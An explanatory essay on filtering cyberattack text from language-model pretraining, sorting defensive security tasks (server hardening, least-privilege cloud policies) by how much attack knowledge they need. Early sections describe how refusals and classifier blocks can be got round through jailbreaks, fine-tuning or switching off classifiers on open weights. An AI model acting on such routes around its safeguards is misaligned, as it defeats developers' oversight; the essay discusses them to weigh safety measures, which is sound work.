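# Defensive security tasks that need little knowledge of attacks

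## What an attack-free model would lack, and how to test a task against it

Defensive security is the work of protecting computers, networks and data from people who want to break in, steal or disrupt. Some of it resembles attacking. Malware analysts take hostile programs apart to see what they do, and penetration testers break into a client's systems, with permission, to find weak points before attackers do. Other parts are more like administration, such as switching off services a new server does not need, deciding which employees may open which files, installing software updates, writing the password policy, and teaching new staff to recognize fraudulent emails.

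Organisations now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, for both sorts of work. Such a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a first phase in which it learns to predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. A good deal of that text concerns security. *RedSage* (2026), which presents a language model specialised in the field, reports finding roughly 125 million candidate documents in a public web corpus. Removing near-duplicates and trimming the collection left about 13 million. The paper also describes a smaller, hand-picked set that combines established security frameworks with penetration-testing write-ups, hacking techniques, sample attack payloads and manuals for command-line tools, all of which are mixed together on the open web.

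Some of the text used to train language models helps attackers, and one response is to remove it before training. An *attack-free model* is a language model trained on text from which the developer has removed material on carrying out cyberattacks. The term does not imply that anyone has built such a model at the frontier. According to an early proposal on an internet forum, the loss would be small because most legitimate users never use attack skills, and the penetration testers, scientists and militaries who do could train their own narrow models. Whether that is right depends on how much knowledge of attacks ordinary defensive tasks require. The answer is not obvious even for installing patches, which is done to close holes that attackers use.

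### Removing knowledge and withholding it

*Pretraining data filtering* means removing chosen documents or passages from the text a model first learns from, so that it never learns what they contain. It is an awkward way to prevent misuse because the developer has to decide what to remove before training starts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers may not discover a poor filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain from scratch. Developers also have two other tools that are more flexible.

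In a *refusal*, the model itself declines a request, although it may have the knowledge to answer. Developers train this behaviour into the model after pretraining. In a *classifier block*, a separate system stops a request or an answer that it flags as risky. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these blocks for Claude Fable 5, a model on general release. Smaller AI systems monitor each exchange and block the reply when they detect a potentially harmful security task. The user gets a notice, and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes the request instead. Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to also stop many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls the safety margin.

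Either way, the knowledge is still in the model. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies with fewer safeguards to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI has loosened both layers for vetted defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), they can use GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had also trained another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse fewer of the riskier "dual-use" requests, which could help both attackers and defenders. The developer of an attack-free model could not unlock attack knowledge for trusted users, because the model never learned it.

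The same fact makes filtering attractive against an attacker. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that refusal training leaves the capability in the underlying model, so an adversary can recover it with a jailbreak (a prompt built to slip past safeguards) or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Casper and colleagues observe that a user who has the weights can switch off an external classifier, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Trying to delete the knowledge after training has not worked well either. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), who name cyber misuse among their concerns, note in *DETER* that fine-tuning can rapidly undo such "unlearning", whereas filtering resists for longer.

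Developers who keep their weights private have also looked at filtering. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried it on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reasoning that such knowledge is difficult to remove afterwards. Filtering is already established in biology. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters for weapons-related text among its priorities.

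Very little of this evidence comes from computer security. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) is an exception. Its method confines knowledge of four subjects, including cybersecurity, to separable parts of a model, and it compares this with data filtering. Security is also probably a harder case than virology, because few people outside a laboratory need to know how a virus becomes more infectious, but a great many people look after computers. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit offensive hacking at all, since offence and defence are so closely intertwined.

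### Four levels of attack knowledge

"Attack knowledge" covers kinds of knowledge that a filter could treat quite differently. It includes both a clerk's awareness that criminals guess passwords and a criminal's knowledge of how to guess them. It can be divided into four levels, illustrated here with password guessing.

| Level | What the person or model knows | Applied to weak passwords |
|---|---|---|
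| 0 | Nothing about attacks | The policy demands fourteen characters, and this setting enforces it |
| 1 | That a kind of attack exists and what it achieves | Attackers guess passwords, and a correct guess lets them into the account |
| 2 | How the attack works, well enough to recognise it or judge a defence | Software tries common and previously leaked passwords in bulk, so length and a cap on attempts both help, and a burst of failed sign-ins is a warning |
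| 3 | How to carry the attack out | Which tools to run, how to prepare the guesses, how to get round the cap |

A *narrow filter* removes only level 3 text. A model trained on what remains could still explain why a cap on attempts works. A *broad filter* also removes level 2 text, including descriptions of vulnerabilities and reports of past incidents. Both filters are meant to keep text at levels 0 and 1.

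The forum proposal was for a broad filter that would exclude every CVE (the public identifier for a known software vulnerability) and its accompanying details, whole classes of vulnerability, the exploit protections built into operating systems and compilers, and security tools, even antivirus capabilities. It listed technical accounts of real incidents as a more debatable candidate. Much of this material is level 2 at most. A typical CVE entry gives the product, the affected versions and the nature of the flaw, and many entries contain no working attack.

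One reader objected that a model with no security knowledge would write insecure code, and that people in a hurry would put it online despite any warning. The author replied that secure programming draws on different knowledge. Programmers need to know the common mistakes and how to avoid them, and that material should probably stay, at least for models that write code. The particular vulnerabilities of the past few years teach a programmer little, but they help an attacker get into unpatched machines. This is a fair reply for programming, but it is weaker for someone deciding which of two hundred machines to patch first, because that work is about particular vulnerabilities.

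Real filters would not separate attack knowledge from defensive knowledge cleanly. Chen and colleagues used a classifier to score each document for harmfulness and dropped those above a threshold, which they could adjust to trade usefulness against safety. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) started with a list of suspect terms and, in one version of their filter, passed documents containing those terms to a classifier. A similar list for cyberattacks would presumably include "exploit" and "malware", which are common in vendors' patch notices. A filter that works on whole documents can remove a hardening guide (instructions for making a system's settings safer) because one paragraph explains what the settings guard against. Rathi and Radford found that filtering individual tokens, the word fragments a model reads, did less damage to neighbouring knowledge than dropping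 documents, though their subject was medicine.

Labels of what counts as hazardous are also unreliable. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) includes a hand check of 128 questions from the cyber portion of WMDP, a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, in which reviewers judged 20 not to be dangerous. One asked which command changes a file's permissions, and another asked which program compresses files. This is level 0 knowledge, and a developer who tuned a filter to such labels could remove ordinary system administration. "Narrow" and "broad" therefore describe what a developer intends to remove, and the actual removal could be wider or more uneven.

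Filtering could also achieve less than the developer hoped. A filter removes text, but the levels describe knowledge, and a capable model may work out some of the missing material from what remains. For example, a model that understands sign-in pages and can program could easily infer password guessing. Casper and colleagues ask whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter, and they note that no theory exists to predict this. The uncertainty is mildly good news for defenders, because an estimate that treats everything in the removed text as lost will tend to overstate what an attack-free model cannot do.

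### Testing a task step by step

Whether a given job survives filtering is hard to judge from its name. "Patch management" sounds safe and "incident response" sounds risky, but both consist of many small steps with different requirements. A more dependable method is to take the job apart:

1. List the steps in the order in which a competent person carries them out.
2. For each step, state what that person must know, and assign it a level.
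3. Ask whether the model must hold that knowledge itself, or whether a document, a database or a tool's output can supply it during the work.

A task survives a narrow filter if no step requires the model to have level 3 knowledge, and a broad filter if no step requires it to have level 2 or level 3 knowledge.

Some experimental evidence supports the distinction between knowledge a model holds and knowledge it is given. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text without documents about dual-use biology. They then used another model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. The researchers consider this a weakness for an open-weight model, since anyone can paste in the missing text. They add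 that a company running a closed model could benefit from it by connecting the model to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only.

The same property could let an attack-free model do a lot of defensive work, but the experiment supports only a modest version of this claim. A model given the abstract mainly had to read it. Much security work requires more than reading, such as judging whether a general warning applies to one company's unusual network. The test should also count information as something that "can be given" only if it exists in writing, arrives in the normal course of the job (a vendor's notice, a scanner's report, the standard the company already follows), and settles the question or comes close. If it were enough that somebody could, in principle, paste a textbook into the prompt, every task would pass and the test would be useless.

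A model finished last month has no training text about a vulnerability published last week, whether or not attack material was filtered out, so whoever works on the vulnerability has to supply the record. But a broad filter might also remove the background needed to interpret a terse record.

Suppose a small firm wants to tighten its password rules. Looking up what the relevant standard requires is level 0, because the answer is in a document. Changing the setting in the account management system is also level 0, and the product's manual helps. Writing to staff to explain the reason for the change needs only level 1, which a model could have under either filter. The job gets harder when an old machine in the warehouse turns out not to accept long passwords, and the manager asks whether limiting sign-in attempts would do instead.

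That question is level 2 because the answer depends on how guessing works. An attacker may have to go through the sign-in screen, where a cap applies, or may be able to guess without limit using a stolen copy of the password file. The standard may cover the case. If it does not, a model behind a narrow filter can still reason about it, while a model behind a broad filter may give a confident answer with little basis. No step reaches level 3. The demanding knowledge was needed for an exception. Exceptions are worth checking in other tasks too, because a list of steps copied from a manual will often leave them out.

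### A published attempt to sort security work

Developers who block requests have already had to sort security work into categories. In 2026, Anthropic published the four that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to distinguish, with examples of each.

| Category | Intended treatment | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Block | Ransomware, malware development, evading detection, stealing data, sabotage of power or water systems |
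| High-risk dual use | Block until there are better controls on who has access | Penetration testing, developing exploits, credential attacks such as password guessing |
| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, block a large fraction as a safety margin | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find |
| Benign use | Allow, apart from false alarms | Defensive configuration, patch deployment, security awareness training, secure coding, log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering |

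Only some of the tasks in the benign row would suit an attack-free model. The row includes configuring firewalls, deploying patches, training staff, general IT administration and disaster planning. But it also includes malware reverse engineering (taking a hostile program apart to establish what it does) and threat hunting (searching for intruders that the alarms have missed), which both require a working grasp of how attacks proceed. Both need level 2 throughout, and reverse engineering often extends into level 3, so a broad filter would make a model much worse at them.

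Conversely, some restricted tasks need little knowledge of attacks. Scanning public systems may trigger a block, but a basic scan involves running a standard tool and reading the result. Phishing that delivers malware is prohibited, but writing the deceptive email takes mostly ordinary language skills, which filtering out attack text would not remove.

Anthropic sorted requests by their risk of misuse. It classed an activity as prohibited use when attackers could gain far more from it than defenders, and it put penetration testing in a separate category because only the tester's authorisation distinguishes it from a crime. These are sensible grounds for deciding what to block, but we can't tell from a task's place on the benign list what a model must know to do it.

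Later changes to the categories support this, because they did not alter what a person or a model has to know to do the work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the next version could be used to find software vulnerabilities, while the safeguards would still redirect penetration testing, exploit generation and the scanning of compiled programs to other models. Malware analysis, in contrast, became more restricted. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the page on access for verified professionals, listed it among the kinds of work that the classifiers may interrupt.

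## Secure configuration: hardening a server to a published benchmark

A server's default settings often allow more than its job requires. Administrators who harden a server commonly take the new settings from a published guide instead of working them out. The two widely used families of guide are the Benchmarks from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, and the Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs) from the US Defense Information Systems Agency. US federal programmes require the STIGs, while commercial rules such as the payment-card standard accept CIS Benchmarks, according to *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (Konala, Kumar and colleagues, 2026).

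*Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (2026) lists benchmarks for products including several versions of Linux, Windows Server, Android, databases, web servers and firewalls. CIS also offers pre-hardened virtual machines and scripts that apply the settings. But the STIGs change every quarter, so the work recurs, and any model, filtered or not, needs to be given the current edition. *SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) cites a vendor's estimate of about 16 hours of work per server per year.

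### How an entry is built

According to its contents list, entries in a CIS Benchmark for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 include a profile, a description, a rationale, the likely impact, an audit procedure and a remediation procedure. IBM's *What are CIS Benchmarks?* describes a basic profile, with settings that are easy to apply and have little effect on the business, and a stricter profile for high-security environments, which takes more planning.

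STIG entries have a similar structure. One forbids logging in directly as root, the administrator account with full control of the system, over SSH, the usual service for controlling Linux machines remotely. Stigaview's *RHEL 9 must not permit direct logons to the root account* rates the severity as medium and gives two main reasons for the rule: individual accounts show who did what, and the rule reduces direct attacks on root's password. In the check, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2024), a command finds the configuration files SSH reads and searches them for the keyword PermitRootLogin. The server fails if the value is "yes" or the line is missing or commented out. The fix, in Tenable's *DISA STIG Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 v2r2*, is to write "PermitRootLogin no" in the main SSH configuration file and restart the service.

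Whoever chose this setting knew how attackers approach SSH, and the entry includes some of that knowledge. The equivalent entry for AlmaLinux, a closely related system, is more explicit. According to its reason field, also on STIG Viewer, everyone knows the username "root", so an attacker already has half of the login and can try to guess the rest. That is level 1 knowledge, and an administrator or a model can pick it up from the guide while doing the job. Even if a filter had removed the guide from the model's training text, the administrator could still give the model a copy.

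Other entries explain much less. A second SSH setting, PermitUserEnvironment, controls whether users may set their own environment variables (named values that programs read when they start) as they log in. STIG Viewer gives only this reason: "SSH environment options potentially allow users to bypass access restriction in some configurations." The entry doesn't say which configurations, or how. The authors presumably knew, at level 2, but the administrator only has to set the value to "no" to comply.

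### Four entries on one server

One example is a server that runs Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and hosts a web application on Apache Tomcat, a common program for running Java applications. Every night a backup machine logs in to the server as root and copies the data. The two SSH entries apply to this server, as do a STIG entry on security updates and a CIS entry on the ownership of Tomcat's files.

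| Entry | Audit | Change | Test | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No direct root login | Search SSH's configuration files for the keyword | Set it to "no" and restart SSH | Log in with a named account, then confirm that SSH refuses root | Restore the old line in the file that set it |
| No user-set environment variables | The same, for the other keyword | Set it to "no" and restart SSH | Run the scheduled jobs that log in remotely | Restore the old line |
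| Vendor's security updates installed | Compare the vendor's list with the installation history | Install what is missing | Start the application and use it | Return to the earlier package version |
| Restricted ownership and permissions on Tomcat's files | List the current owners and permissions | Run the two commands in the guide | Check that Tomcat can read its settings and write its logs | Reapply the recorded values |

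All sixteen cells are level 0. The guides supply most of the audit and change columns, while testing and rollback depend on the particular server and take skill. An administrator who forbids root logins before checking that a named account has administrative rights can lock everyone out. A command that resets the owner of every file in a folder erases the record of the previous owners, so somebody has to save it first. Avoiding these mistakes takes knowledge of Linux, and an attack-free model could have as much of that as any other model.

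The root login entry shows how awkward level 0 can be. Red Hat, which makes this version of Linux, has a support article, *How to disable root log in via ssh in RHEL 9/10*, for customers who wrote "no" in the main file and found that root could still log in. SSH generally uses the first value it reads for a setting, and recent versions may read other files before that line. An administrator who inspected only the main file would record a pass on a server that still allowed root to log in. The AlmaLinux check avoids this mistake by printing the value that SSH actually uses.

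The update entry involves deciding how urgent an update is, which does depend on knowledge of attacks. In the version published by ComplianceAsCode, an open-source project that automates these guides, notices from US Cyber Command can override the usual update schedule. The administrator then works to a deadline based on someone else's judgment of the danger.

### When a setting breaks something

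The morning after the change, the backup has failed. The SSH log shows that the server refused a root login from the backup machine, so an administrator can diagnose the problem in a few minutes without any knowledge of attacks. Undoing the change can take longer. A second Red Hat article covers customers who could not log in as root after applying a CIS Benchmark. On version 8 of the system, they can restore root login by editing the main SSH configuration file. On versions 9 and 10, editing that file has no effect because the hardening tool put its setting in a separate file, which they have to edit instead.

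A better repair is to keep the setting and change the backup. The administrator creates an account for the backup machine and allows it to do only what the backup needs. Level 1 is enough to see why this is worth an afternoon's work. An attacker who gets into the server as root controls all of it, but should control much less after getting in as the backup account. The only other thing the administrator needs to find out is which files the backup reads, and the product's manual or a trial run will show that.

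### Choosing between two compensating measures

If the backup product works only as root and its maker will not support anything else, the administrator needs an exception and another measure to compensate for it. One option is to accept root logins only with a cryptographic key and only from the backup machine's address. The other is to accept the key from any address but let it start only the backup program.

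Level 1 knowledge helps a good deal here. Attackers guess passwords, steal keys and take over machines. Both options prevent password guessing because neither uses a password. The address rule stops a thief who has copied the key to another computer, but not one working from the backup machine itself. The single-program rule limits the damage in both cases, so it looks like the better choice.

The single-program rule is better only if nobody can make that program do something else, and this is level 2. Some backup programs can overwrite any file or start other programs if the caller supplies the right options. Some environment variables change which code a program loads when it starts, so a user who can set them may be able to escape the restriction. This is one reason the PermitUserEnvironment entry matters. An administrator who relied on the single-program rule but had relaxed PermitUserEnvironment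 for an unrelated application could undo the protection without noticing. The guide's one-sentence reason for the entry contains a hint of this connection, but it is easy to miss.

A model behind a narrow filter should be able to work this through. One behind a broad filter could probably reach the same recommendation but could not assess how reliable it is. Often that will not matter much, because SSH can apply both restrictions to the same key with very little effort, so nobody has to rank them. The missing knowledge matters more when each measure is expensive and the organisation can afford only one.

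### A system that no guide covers

The application itself has no benchmark, because a contractor wrote it for this one organisation, but there are benchmarks for Tomcat and the machine underneath. For the application, the administrator can make the checks that recur in those guides: which services accept connections and whether anyone uses them, whether the original passwords are still in place, whether the program runs as root when it could run with fewer privileges, and whether it keeps a log. These checks need level 1 at most.

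Hardening can also start from what an application normally does. *KubeGuard* (2025) uses language models to harden Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines, by analysing the applications' runtime logs as well as their configuration files. If the logs cover a representative period and show that a program never uses a permission, the administrator can remove that permission without knowing how an attacker would have used it.

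This works for features that nobody uses, but helps much less with a risky feature that has to stay on. Suppose customers upload files to the application. At level 1, the administrator knows that a malicious file might let its sender take over the server, and can restrict who may upload files and give the importing program an account with few permissions. Level 2 includes knowing which file types are dangerous to unpack, or why the uploads must not sit in a folder from which Tomcat runs code. Some of this knowledge appears in ordinary guidance on secure programming, which even the broad filter in the forum proposal would probably have kept for models that write code. A broad filter without that exception would leave a real gap here.

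### What language models get wrong

Researchers have tested language models on much of this work. The tests described below show what made ordinary models fail and how much written guidance helped. They cannot show directly how much filtering would hurt performance, because none of them used a filtered model.

The experiment by Hamara and colleagues is the closest to the server example. They prepared three virtual machines running Rocky Linux 9, another relative of Red Hat's system, and had six models repair the faults that a STIG scanner found. In each run, one agent sorted the findings, a second proposed a fix and two more reviewed it. If both approved, the second agent made the change and the scanner checked that item again. The agents had up to three attempts at each finding. They could not apply rules on disk partitions because a mistake could leave the machine unable to start. The best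 model, gpt-oss-120b, fixed 110 of 150 findings on the largest machine, or 73%. Trinity Large, which has more than three times as many parameters, fixed 37.

The researchers suspect that skill with tools, and so with gathering information about the machine, mattered more than what the models remembered from training. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately or sort the failures by cause. On the smallest machine, gpt-oss-120b fixed only 4 of 13 findings. They say this is because all three machines shared a core of hard-to-fix faults, while the larger ones also had many with mechanical fixes, such as changing file permissions and upgrading packages. The system has no formal rollback yet.

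Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026), in *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, come closer to separating the kinds of knowledge. They gave six models 10,000 Kubernetes configuration files containing 13,495 distinct faults. A repair counted only if the file was valid and three scanners no longer flagged it. Given only the file, GPT-5.4 corrected 44% of the faults, and 30% of its outputs were not readable as configuration. When the prompt also named the type of fault, such as "TLS not enforced" (a missing encryption requirement), it corrected 90%. Adding a description of the problem and its consequences raised the rate by less than one percentage point, although it reduced the number of new faults the model introduced from 519 to 392. Adding a program that enforces the official format raised the rate to 98.6%.

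Level 0, the name of the fault, accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The explanation might have added little because GPT-5.4 had already learned why the settings mattered, and a filtered model might benefit more from it. Many of the faults, such as a missing memory limit, also concerned reliability more than security. Still, a scanner normally supplies the name of the fault. *LLMSecConfig* (2025) describes another scan-and-repair system, and its sample output gives the broken rule, the file, the lines and a link to instructions.

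Cloud templates, the text files that tools such as Terraform use to build an organisation's storage, networks and keys, are harder. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilhao and Kreutz, 2026) tested seven models on 17 scenarios with three levels of security detail in the prompt, for 3,570 attempts in all. When the prompt didn't mention security, 4 of Claude Opus 4's 134 usable templates passed the more lenient of two scanners. General advice to encrypt data and block public access raised that to 102, and a list of the exact checks raised it to 124. On the stricter scanner, 0, 4 and 31 templates passed at the same three levels. Two of the checks that templates most often failed on that scanner were for event notifications and a copy in a second region, which have more to do with monitoring and continuity than with keeping an attacker out.

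GPT-5.4 had 51 passes on the lenient scanner with the general advice, but 24 with the most detailed prompt. It attempted more elaborate arrangements with the detailed prompt, and in some of its invalid templates an encryption key and a log each depended on the other, which Terraform cannot build. Other models used syntax that the cloud provider's plug-in no longer supported. Vargas and colleagues attribute the strongest models' invalid templates to gaps in knowledge of Terraform "rather than security unawareness".

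Invented options are another common error. In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, now an old model, 458 Terraform tasks, and it succeeded on 27%. It used an unsupported option 326 times. The researchers searched years of release notes and found that in 309 of those cases the option had apparently never existed. Supplying the documentation in a structured form raised the success rate to 63%.

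A small error in one setting can void a whole configuration file. In *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?*, Vaidya, Patwardhan and Kundu (2025) had several older models write the Linux file that sets password rules. Linux ignored options that do not exist, but one invalid value, such as text where a number belongs, made it discard the entire file and use its defaults. A model from Cohere left out equals signs in three of its five files for one policy, so those files would have enforced nothing. An administrator who tried to set a forbidden password would catch the failure at once.

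Models can also fail when given too many instructions at once. Konala and colleagues asked 16 models for scripts to install Tomcat and the database MongoDB. Without security guidance, every model produced insecure scripts. None protected stored passwords properly, and six failed to set file permissions. With the CIS text in the prompt, four models produced compliant scripts, and the best met 95% to 100% of the requirements, compared with 23% to 43% for scripts written by people. The other twelve could write the code but failed to follow so many requirements at once. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

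So the errors came mainly from gaps in product knowledge, invalid syntax and failures to follow instructions, and attack knowledge did not prevent them. *Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) supports this point by comparing templates from 12 model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, with 634 written by people. Among templates of similar size, the models' had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many scanner warnings per resource. Part of the difference arose because 52 of the 100 prompts asked for something insecure, such as an open port, but the models also did worse than people on the remaining prompts. Their training data presumably included plenty about attacks, but that did not lead them to choose safe settings without being asked.

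All these scores count rules that a program can check. The documentation of *FDE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that deploy software, warns that its hardening checks verify specific properties, not the absence of vulnerabilities. Such a score would not reflect the choice between two restrictions on a backup key, which would also be difficult to grade. When Shaw asked three cloud-security practitioners to rate the scenarios' relevance as security tests, their agreement was 0.059, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

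## Access control design: writing a least-privilege policy for a cloud service

Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its work requires. For example, an administrator might give a backup program its own account, with access only to the files it copies. Applying the principle to a whole company means writing an access policy. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines such a policy as a function that takes a request and returns either "allow" or "deny". The request has four parts: the subject who is asking, the action, the resource, and the context, such as the time or the network the request comes from.

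A policy is correct if it allows the requests the organisation wants to allow and denies the rest. This definition does not involve attackers. The policy should deny an unwanted request whether it comes from a thief or from a colleague who opened the wrong folder.

Companies commonly write the rules in one of two ways. In role-based access control, people get permissions by belonging to a role, so a new accountant gets the same permissions as the other accountants. In attribute-based access control, a rule compares properties of the request, so support staff might be allowed to read an invoice only if its region matches their own. With roles alone, a company with three sales regions would need three support roles to get the same result. The attribute rule is shorter, but it works only if every invoice is labeled with the correct region, and anyone who can edit the labels can change who has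 access.

### From 750 permissions to 19

Suppose a twelve-person company sells furniture online and keeps its files in Amazon S3, the cloud storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). It has three buckets (S3's top-level containers), one each for product photos, invoices and backups. Four groups of staff and a nightly backup program use them. When the company had two people, somebody wrote a policy that lets every account perform every storage action on every bucket, and nobody has changed it since.

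The operations table in AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon S3* lists 150 storage actions, from reading a file to changing who may read it. With five roles, that makes 750 possible permissions.

| Role | What the work requires | Actions before | Actions after | Buckets after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers (3 people) | Add, replace and remove product photos | 150 | 4: list, read, write, delete | Photos |
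| Accountants (2) | File and consult invoices | 150 | 3: list, read, write | Invoices |
| Support (5) | Look up invoices for customers | 150 | 2: list, read | Invoices |
| Backup program | Copy photos and invoices every night | 150 | 3: list, read, write | Lists and reads photos and invoices, writes to backups |
| Administrators (2) | Restore lost files, manage each bucket's policy and its rule for removing old files | 150 | 7: list, read, write, and view and change both kinds of rule | Lists and reads backups, writes to photos and invoices, manages rules on all three |
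| Total | | 750 | 19 | |

Each of the 19 remaining permissions also covers only the named buckets, whereas the old ones covered everything. AWS labels 24 of the 150 actions "Permissions management", and most of those can change who has access to the data. The old policy gave all 24 to each of the five roles, for a total of 120 permissions. The new policy keeps only one, the administrators' permission to change a bucket's policy.

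To write the new policy, an administrator asks each group what it does and compares the answers with the access logs. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a tool that reads up to 90 days of logs and drafts a policy from the activity it finds, which a person then reviews. The draft would be of limited use here because the tool does not identify individual actions on stored files, such as reading or writing one. The company would have to turn on separate logging for those requests and review the logs itself.

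Neither source is enough alone. If nobody has restored a backup in the past 90 days, a policy built only from the logs would leave the administrators unable to restore one when they need to. The logs might also show support staff deleting invoices, but not whether this is part of their job. The administrator therefore asks the support manager, who explains that customers sometimes receive duplicates and that the accountants should cancel those in the accounting system instead.

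The backup program can write files but not delete them. According to the product manual, though, writing a file under an existing name replaces the old one unless the company turns on versioning. With versioning on, S3 keeps the older copy, and removing that copy takes a separate permission that no role in the table has.

All of this is level 0 except the reason for doing it, which is level 1. A criminal with a support worker's password could delete every backup under the old policy, but can only list and read invoices under the new one. That would still leak customer data, but the company could go on trading.

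### Asking about every possible request

The administrator can test the new policy with a few sample requests, for instance to confirm that a support worker can read an invoice but can't delete one. AWS points out in an article about Cedar, its open-source policy language, that such tests catch only obvious problems. There are far too many possible requests to try them all, but a program called an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") can analyze them all together. It takes a formula with unknowns and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

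The first step is to turn the policy into a formula. AWS allows a request if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does. If A₁, A₂ and so on stand for the conditions in the "allow" statements, and D₁, D₂ and so on for those in the "deny" statements, the policy becomes

P = (A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The unknowns are the parts of the request: who, what, on which resource, in what context. The administrator then writes a second formula, B, for the set of requests that are acceptable, and gives the solver P ∧ ¬B. A solution is a request that the policy allows and the administrator did not intend.

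Suppose the furniture company decides that only designers may delete files, and that they may delete only photos. The solver would find a violation in the old policy, such as permission for a support worker to delete a backup. It would find none in the new policy, which amounts to a proof that the policy grants no deletion outside the rule.

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes Zelkova, a tool of this kind that AWS built. Its example is a university course folder. One policy lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Another lets everybody read everything in the folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova establishes that the second policy allows everything the first does and more, although it looks like a shorter way of writing the first. Under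 the second policy, anyone on the internet who is not a student can read the answers, and students can read other files in the folder, such as a class roster.

Many human reviewers would miss the mistake in the other example. A policy lets anyone send messages to a queue if the messages come from one named source. One version of the policy puts the prefix "ForAllValues" in front of that condition, which makes the condition also hold when a request names no source at all, so anyone can send messages. The tool detects this because whether the source field is present is one of the unknowns in its formula, and it doesn't need a record of anyone exploiting the mistake.

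Wildcards in names make these problems very hard in theory, but Zelkova solved 99% of a million randomly chosen cases within 160 milliseconds. The result is "unknown" if the solver runs out of time or the tool cannot translate part of the policy. A careful administrator should treat that result as a failure. The version Backes and colleagues describe returned only a verdict, but they planned to add the offending request so that users could see what was wrong.

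Someone still has to choose B. Zelkova has built-in checks for common choices, such as no public access, and a company can write its own in the ordinary policy language. Deciding that backups deserve special protection requires knowing that criminals destroy them to make victims pay, which is level 1 knowledge, but not how the criminals reach them.

Many requests depend on several policies at once, and checking each one separately can give the wrong answer. In an example from *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025), a role in one AWS account requests a file from another account's photo bucket. The bucket's policy grants access to the first account as a whole without mentioning the role, so a check of that policy alone finds no access for the role. But the request succeeds, because AWS lets a trusted account delegate its access and the role's own policy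 allows it to read the bucket. The paper's tool, which builds on Zelkova, models this delegation explicitly. It agreed with AWS's real authorisation engine on all of the about 1,500 generated test cases. The tests also revealed two cases that AWS's public documentation had not covered properly.

### When harmless permissions add up

A policy can pass these checks and still give someone more power than anybody intended, because some permissions allow their holder to gain others. The furniture company's administrators cannot delete an invoice, but they can change the invoice bucket's policy to give themselves that right. Less obviously, they can also change the rule for removing old files, and shortening the period from seven years to one day would in effect delete nearly everything. The company may well accept both risks from two trusted people, but it would not want support staff to have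 the same powers.

Privilege escalation, in which a user gains more access than intended, can take several steps, each of which the policy permits. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) describes a well-known example involving two permissions, one to start a virtual machine and another to pass a role to a service. Either may be reasonable for someone's job, but a person who has both may be able to start a machine with a more powerful role and use it to act with that role's permissions.

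This is a reachability problem, which means finding out whether a path exists from one point in a graph to another. *CloudLens* (2024) represents the state of a system as a list of entries such as "this identity has this permission on this resource". Some permissions let their holder add an entry to the list. Each possible list can be treated as a point in a graph, with an arrow from one point to another wherever somebody's permissions allow that change. The administrator wants to know whether any path leads from today's list to one in which, say, a support worker can delete backups. A program can search the paths much more thoroughly than a person can. The organisation simulated in *Scalable Privilege Analysis* has 250 users, 45 roles and 180 storage buckets, already too many to trace by hand.

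The search doesn't require knowing how an attacker would get in. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026), which concerns internet-connected devices, assumes that an attacker can take complete control of a device and make it do anything its policy allows, then works out where information could flow. This assumption covers every method of taking over the device, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

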